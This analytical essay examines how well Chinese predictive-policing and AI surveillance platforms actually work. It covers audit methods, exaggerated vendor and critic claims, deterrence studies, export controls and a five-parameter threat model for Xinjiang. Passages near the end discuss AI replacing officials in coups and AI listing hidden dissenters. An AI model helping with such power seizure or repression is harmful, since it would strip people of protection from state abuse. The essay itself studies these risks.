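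| It forecasts | Alerts that name a future place and time | Every alert reports something that has already happened, such as a ticket purchase |
| The software makes the forecast | Code, a model file, or output that appears without an analyst | Drafts showing that analysts write the warnings |
| The forecasts are good | Every alert, plus a separate record of protests | A simple list does as well |
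| Police action doesn't explain the result | What happened after alerts that police ignored | Protests are no more common after ignored alerts than elsewhere |

The sub-claims about use and forecasting come first because they are the easiest to check. On the evidence so far, the Zhangjiakou platform does not forecast, because its automatic warnings would only report where a listed person already is.

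Suppose that a platform passes these checks and that a leak contains a year of its alerts for 100 districts. Protests took place in 52 of the 5,200 district-weeks. The platform issued 260 alerts, of which 26 were correct. The company can truthfully advertise that it predicted half of all unrest, although no protest followed nine in ten of its alerts. Random alerts would have been right only 1 per cent of the time, so 10 per cent is still a real achievement.

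The relevant comparison is with what police could do without the platform. They could put the five districts with the most protests in the previous year on alert every week, which also makes 260 alerts. If 30 of the 52 protests were in those districts, this method would have outperformed the platform.

The company will object that police prevented the predicted protests that didn't happen. This may be true, so the auditor looks at the alerts that police did not act on. Suppose the platform issued 260 alerts, of which 26 were followed by protests, and police sent officers after 200 but ignored 60 because they were short of staff. If 6 of the ignored alerts and 20 of the others were followed by protests, the rate is 10 per cent in both groups, and the officers made no visible difference. If the figures are 24 and 2, the alerts were right about 40 per cent of the time and the officers stopped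 most of the protests that would have happened. The comparison is fair only if police didn't choose which alerts to ignore by how serious they looked. They probably did, so the auditor also needs to know how officers decided.

The separate record of protests is the other weak point. If the auditor uses the police's own list, officers may have logged a small gathering as a protest because an alert had led them to expect one. Videos and witness accounts avoid this problem, but censors remove videos, and a protest that nobody outside heard of will look like a false alarm. An outsider could probably settle the questions of use and forecasting with a few tenders, a manual and interviews with two or three former officers. Measuring accuracy requires the alert log, which so far no outsider has obtained for any of these platforms.

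## How exaggerated claims distort threat models

Without an alert log, anyone judging a predictive police platform has to rely partly on claims by other people, who often have reasons to exaggerate what it can do. Those claims then enter the threat models of activists deciding whether to carry a phone, governments deciding which exports to ban, and researchers asking whether AI could make a tyranny permanent.

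### Who gains when a system sounds stronger

Vivian Wang's *China's security state sells an AI dream*, a 2025 New York Times report, describes a conference in a Beijing hotel where executives seeking contracts pitched AI to police officers from across China. One chief executive suggested that software could help police understand a person's state of mind from medical records, online shopping and smart home appliances. Wang found it hard to tell which systems worked and which were hype. One of the companies, SDIC Intelligence, had won a more ordinary contract. For $2 million, it was to help the city of Dongguan profile phone users from their movements, deliveries and contacts, which is mostly a matter of joining records.

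The same industry understates what its products can do when it speaks to audiences abroad. Huawei and Dahua denied selling ethnicity recognition after outsiders found it in a test report and in published code. A vendor's boasts to the police and its denials to newspapers are therefore both poor evidence of what its products can do.

Officials need successes to report. In 2024 Premier Li Qiang launched the "AI+" policy, which aims to spread AI through the whole economy. China Media Project notes that, in his report to the legislature, he said AI could swiftly modernise "social governance", a term that includes containing unrest. A police bureau that buys a platform has therefore done what Beijing asked, whether or not the platform works. The New York Times' *An Invisible Cage* cites a state media story about an automated alert on a man who often entered a residential compound with different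 companions. Police investigated and found that he was part of a pyramid scheme. The story may well be true, but state media are unlikely to report how often the same rule flagged innocent people, such as estate agents.

A government may also want to seem all-seeing. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "panopticon bluff", after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could be watching any inmate at any moment. People who believe in an all-knowing algorithm censor themselves, with no further effort by the state. But the Chinese state doesn't always try to seem all-seeing. According to *Knowing Is Disturbing*, a study based on a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, authoritarian governments largely conceal digital control from the public. People who were told about it in the study felt slightly more negative emotion and much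 less positive emotion. A government that boasts about its surveillance may therefore frighten people but lose their goodwill. Beijing seems to have made a different choice in Xinjiang, where checkpoints are conspicuous, than in most of the country.

Critics and journalists have a more sympathetic motive for exaggerating, since a striking story may help the victims. Earlier examples include the headline about "superuser" access to 100 million phones, which applied only to rooted ones. Policy papers can exaggerate too. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) uses leaked documents from Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet filters, to argue for stricter American export controls. Near the start, it says that data which once needed "armies of human analysts" can now be used to profile individuals at scale. Two pages later, it describes Geedge's researchers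 as "exploring" this and says that the systems' current capabilities remain unclear. The paper's evidence supports only the second description.

### Whether belief alone deters people

A surveillance system that doesn't work can still make people obey if they think the state is watching. Alison Sile Chen-Zhao, who studies AI and surveillance at the University of California San Diego, told Wang that surveillance does not need to be very accurate to have the desired effect.

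The best experimental evidence comes from Kazakhstan, where Karpa (2026) surveyed 5,025 people online in November 2023 for *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*. Before the political questions, some participants read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity. Others read an assurance that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a control group read neither. The reminder made people 3.3 percentage points less likely to answer sensitive questions, and the assurance made no detectable difference. The reminder's effect was 6.1 points among people who regularly followed foreign media and 0.9 points among everyone else.

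These effects are small, but the control group lived under the same government, so the experiment measured only the effect of one more reminder. Skipping a survey question is also much easier than staying away from a protest one cares about. The result about foreign media is a problem for critics, because the people who fell silent most readily are also the most likely to read foreign exposés. An exaggerated exposé may therefore frighten its own readers most.

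Fear of surveillance also seems to wear off. *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) uses two Chinese pilot projects that coincided with national social surveys. Compliance rose significantly when the surveillance was new, then declined as people got used to it and revised their estimates of the risk. Reinforcing the surveillance did not restore the initial effect.

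Actual identification may deter protest more than the feeling of being watched. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, used computer vision to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with 136,330 protests. In the most heavily monitored places, cameras reduced protests within about 200 metres, though some protests may have moved slightly further away. The density of cameras had no reliable effect on a city's total number of protests, as it should have if visible cameras deterred people by belief alone. Cities that had bought more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. This link between face recognition and fewer protests is a correlation based on purchasing records, and cities that buy a lot of face recognition may also have more police or mayors who are more worried about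 unrest.

### Pei's case for informants and organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's surveillance depends more on people than on machines. He calls its aim "preventive repression", stopping opposition before it acts, and traces it to the lesson the party drew from Tiananmen in 1989. In an interview with Kuo (2024), Pei said the Chinese system is distinctive because it spreads the work over police, universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, with a party committee at every level to coordinate them.

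Pei's estimates show why the police could not carry out this surveillance alone. *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024) gives his estimates of up to 15 million informants and of surveillance programmes covering 0.76 to 0.91 per cent of the population, or roughly 11 to 13 million people. He thinks the police's domestic security branch has about 100,000 agents, so each would have more than 100 people to watch. East Germany's Stasi had 91,000 full-time officers, and the same ratio to population would give China 8.4 million officers. The informants outnumber the people under surveillance, but only about 3 per cent of what they report concerns suspected enemies of the state. The rest is about local troubles. Pei's estimates are extrapolations from yearbooks that local governments publish.

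Researchers' findings in Xinjiang, from cadres visiting homes to committees meeting twice a day, fit Pei's argument well, but they also show where he underrates the software. Pei told Cheung that the technology is "relatively easy to defeat", for example by wrapping a phone in foil. In Xinjiang, however, a phone that vanished from the network could set off an "off-grid" alert and bring an official to the door, so using foil could itself draw attention. Pei also says that technology makes China's system much more powerful than the Stasi, so his claim is about the relative importance of people and technology.

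In *Pei's Sentinel State*, Alrawi (2024) praises the book's evidence but wanted more theory, including on the chilling effect, where people avoid lawful behaviour because it might look suspicious. This gap matters because a count of informants leaves out everyone who stays quiet without being watched.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, grants that the system still needs people to knock on doors but thinks this is ending. The Stasi collected more than its analysts could process, and Weber argues that electronic records and AI have removed that limit. In March 2025 Lenovo introduced a city-management system whose AI agents can carry out decisions as well as suggest them, and chose Wuyishan and Yichang as its first two cities. Hangzhou's police introduced a humanoid patrol robot the same month.

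Weber's most frightening example, in which an AI agent identifies every protester and blocks them from public transport, is openly hypothetical. Much of the rest comes from launch announcements, which tend to exaggerate, like other sales material. Chinese police still follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and their robots can't make arrests. Weber's claim about processing records is much better supported, since several Chinese offices have already used language models to read posts and write reports.

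Pei and Weber agree that China's surveillance system is bad at anticipating unexpected events. Pei says that it watches known threats but cannot foresee unknown ones, and that the November 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns caught Beijing off guard. Weber gives the example of students in Zhengzhou who began cycling 65 kilometres to Kaifeng at night in 2024. Officials watched the rides for weeks with drones and cameras, but the size of the crowds still shocked them.

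### Mistakes that follow from the wrong picture

Exaggerated claims about prediction lead to bad advice. Someone in Urumqi who thinks the police can read intentions may conclude that no precaution is worth taking. If they knew the IJOP app's rules, they would at least avoid registering a new SIM card in a son's name, which Aylin's mother did before she was detained. The rules may have changed since 2017, but knowing a specific old rule is still more useful than a general fear of surveillance.

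Overlooking the people who make surveillance work leads to mistakes about exports. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) find that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than mature democracies to import surveillance AI, and more likely to get it from China than from other exporters. Pei told Kuo that these buyers will see real improvements, but that hardware alone won't give them China's capabilities. A ministry can buy cameras quickly, but building a party cell in every village takes decades. Buyers that lack this organisation may use violence instead. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that Iran's cameras didn't keep millions of people off the streets in January 2026, and that the regime survived by shooting protesters. They put the possible death toll above 30,000.

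Even a crude system can do harm, which is easy to overlook. In 2022, savers in Henan province who had lost access to their money in a banking scandal planned to travel and protest. Local officials reportedly turned the savers' Covid health codes red, which barred them from travelling. This required only a list of names and the ability to change a code's colour.

Anastasopoulos and Lian sometimes come close to this mistake. They argue that because real threats are rare, most alerts would be false, and a regime would have to either ignore them or waste effort and anger the public by pursuing them. Their arithmetic is right, and better AI won't remove the problem. But it only constrains a government that cares about the errors or fears the public's reaction. In southern Xinjiang, officials sent most of the people on one week's list to camps, and nobody was in a position to object.

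Export controls show how a threat model can lead policymakers to target the wrong component. Wang writes that Washington has cited China's use of advanced computing for surveillance as one reason for restricting chip sales. But the systems that outsiders have examined mostly join tables, apply rules and compare hashes, which an ordinary server can do. The American products that Xinjiang's engineers said they couldn't replace were database programs. Pei expects sanctions on Chinese surveillance firms to have only a modest long-term effect, because China now makes most of the technology itself.

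Benson and Goldstein have the best evidence on the other side. In documents from 2024, Geedge's researchers discuss "GPU limitations" in their plans to profile "harmful" people with language models, then move towards knowledge graphs and ways of getting more out of the chips they had. The timing fits the tightening of controls in October 2023, so the controls probably delayed this predictive work, which nobody has shown to be effective. But they did not prevent the tracking of known people and their contacts, which knowledge graphs do well and police platforms have been shown to do.

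Language models need graphics chips, but reading text doesn't take many. A city that monitors a million posts a day, each about 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), has to process about 2,300 tokens a second. One data-centre card running a small model can read something like 10,000. Reading 100 short messages a day, of about 50 tokens each, from each of China's 1.4 billion people would take about 8,000 such cards, which is few for a large technology company. Training the models, or analysing video from the 700 million cameras that Weber counts, would take vastly more. Controls on chips are therefore easier to justify as a way to slow video analysis and model development than as a way to stop police from reading posts. The US government has since allowed vetted Chinese customers to buy more advanced chips, though Benson and Goldstein report that the Chinese government blocked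 the orders, partly to encourage domestic chips.

### Surveillance in arguments about lasting tyranny

Some writers worry that AI could make a dictatorship last indefinitely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that war, resistance and failed successions have usually brought totalitarian states down. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview, says that a lasting one would have to eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. According to the overview, there is some chance that AI, surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber warfare will soon make this possible.

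Surveillance mainly affects internal resistance. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), an early treatment of whether totalitarianism could become permanent, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that better surveillance would help a regime root out dissent but probably wouldn't make it last longer. Committed totalitarian leaders had managed well enough without it, and their regimes softened when less committed successors took over. Caplan was more worried about technologies that could solve the succession problem, such as ways to extend a leader's life, and about a world government that left no freer country to compare with. Police apps affect neither, so if Caplan is right, even a system that worked exactly as advertised would not make a tyranny permanent.

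The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered surveillance as a protection against dangerous technology. His vulnerable world hypothesis, published in 2019, holds that continued invention may produce a technology that makes the destruction of civilisation very likely unless the world is governed quite differently. An example would be a way for one person to make a devastating pathogen at home. A reply to the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes Bostrom as saying that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect against many such dangers, and that the strength of this argument for them depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. The reply stresses that he also discusses the downsides.

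Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with AI screening the recordings and human officers reviewing anything suspicious. The staffing looks feasible. If the AI flagged one in 1,000 of eight billion wearers each day and each review took five minutes, about 83,000 reviewers working eight-hour days could handle it. They would also be judging an act on video, which is far easier than judging a stranger's loyalties, as officials in Xinjiang had to. Detection is the weak point, because nobody has recordings of people building weapons of mass destruction at home from which to train the AI. Vendors' claims make both Bostrom's protection and Caplan's threat look closer than they are.

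More recent work on power seizure depends less on prediction. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse, and that AI could replace them. The Xinjiang records support the first point, since officials in Hotan detained a far larger share of the people the IJOP named than officials in Kizilsu did. A system that acted on its own would have removed whatever caused that difference. The records also give reason not to rely on human refusal, because most officials obeyed, many out of fear.

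In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests that a powerful enough AI might list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who have never said so. The forensic evidence supports part of this premise. States can collect and link huge numbers of records, and language models can recognise opinions that people express indirectly. However, no audit or leak has shown a system that reliably identifies opinions people have never expressed. That may be because the evidence is old and Amodei's claim is about future systems.

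### The opposite mistake

The IJOP app's drop-down menus may lead readers to underestimate current state surveillance, because the app and the Urumqi database both date from before language models could do useful office work. ASPI reports that the party has since created market mechanisms to encourage companies to innovate in AI censorship.

Under the old system, officials' fatigue gave some protection to the people they monitored. The official who told Human Rights Watch about villagers' "off-grid" alerts described asking them a leading question and recording that all was well. A language model could compare that answer with the villager's petrol purchases and checkpoint stops, find that nobody had been in the fields that day, and send the task back. It could do this without predicting anything, just by reading the files that officials used to skim, and it would check the last case of the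 week as carefully as the first.

### A threat model with five parameters

The competing accounts are easier to compare if each is described by the same five quantities. Coverage is the share of people on whom the state has useful data. Detection is how well the system finds the people the state is looking for. Labour per flag is the time officials need to check one name. Tolerance of error is how ready the state is to punish people it hasn't cleared, and coercive power is how many people it can punish. The figures below are for southern Xinjiang in the week of June 2017 when the IJOP named 24,412 people.

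| Parameter | As advertised | As found | With language models added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everyone, all the time | Basic records on nearly everyone, patchy messages and calls | The same records, but software can read the free text |
| Detection | Finds attackers before they act | Finds listed people, mismatched records and forbidden files | Also finds indirectly expressed opinions; prediction still unproven |
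| Labour per flag | Almost none | About 4 hours for a quick check, 40 for a proper inquiry | Perhaps 16 hours for a proper inquiry |
| Tolerance of error | Hardly needed, as errors are rare | Very high: officials detained people they could not clear | Whatever leaders decide |
| Coercive power | A few arrests | 16,389 people in camps or criminal detention in one week | About the same, until machines can make arrests |

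The 16-hour figure assumes that a proper inquiry takes 40 hours, 15 spent talking to people and 25 reading and writing, and that a model cuts the 25 to one. Using the earlier rough figure of 500,000 official hours a week, officials in 2017 could have properly investigated 12,500 of the flagged people in a week without a model, leaving about 11,900 unexamined. The bulletin records 16,389 detentions, so a shortage of time could not explain all of them even if officials had spent every hour on proper inquiries. With a model, investigating everyone flagged would take about 391,000 hours, which is less than the officials had.

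What a government would do with this depends on how much error it tolerates. It could clear thousands of people if it cared about innocence, or raise the number of names to 31,250 a week and investigate them all if it wanted more detainees. If a trip to Kazakhstan is itself grounds for detention, a careful inquiry will only confirm that the trip took place.

The labour each flag requires also depends on the punishment. In 2020, Moscow's quarantine app brought that labour close to zero without a language model, because a fine doesn't require a visit. The agents Weber describes would also need little labour, because they could carry out punishments themselves, such as cancelling a dissident's train ticket.

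Pei, in his warning about the economy, told Cheung that a rise from 1 to 2 per cent in the share of people the state considers threats could overwhelm the system. If each case took 16 hours instead of 40, the same officials could handle two and a half times as many, which would absorb that increase. This estimate depends on the 16-hour figure, which is a guess, and it leaves out the informants and guards whose work a model doesn't shorten.

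To find out which way the extra capacity is going, researchers could look in any new leak for people whom officials had checked and cleared, a category missing from the 2017 bulletin.
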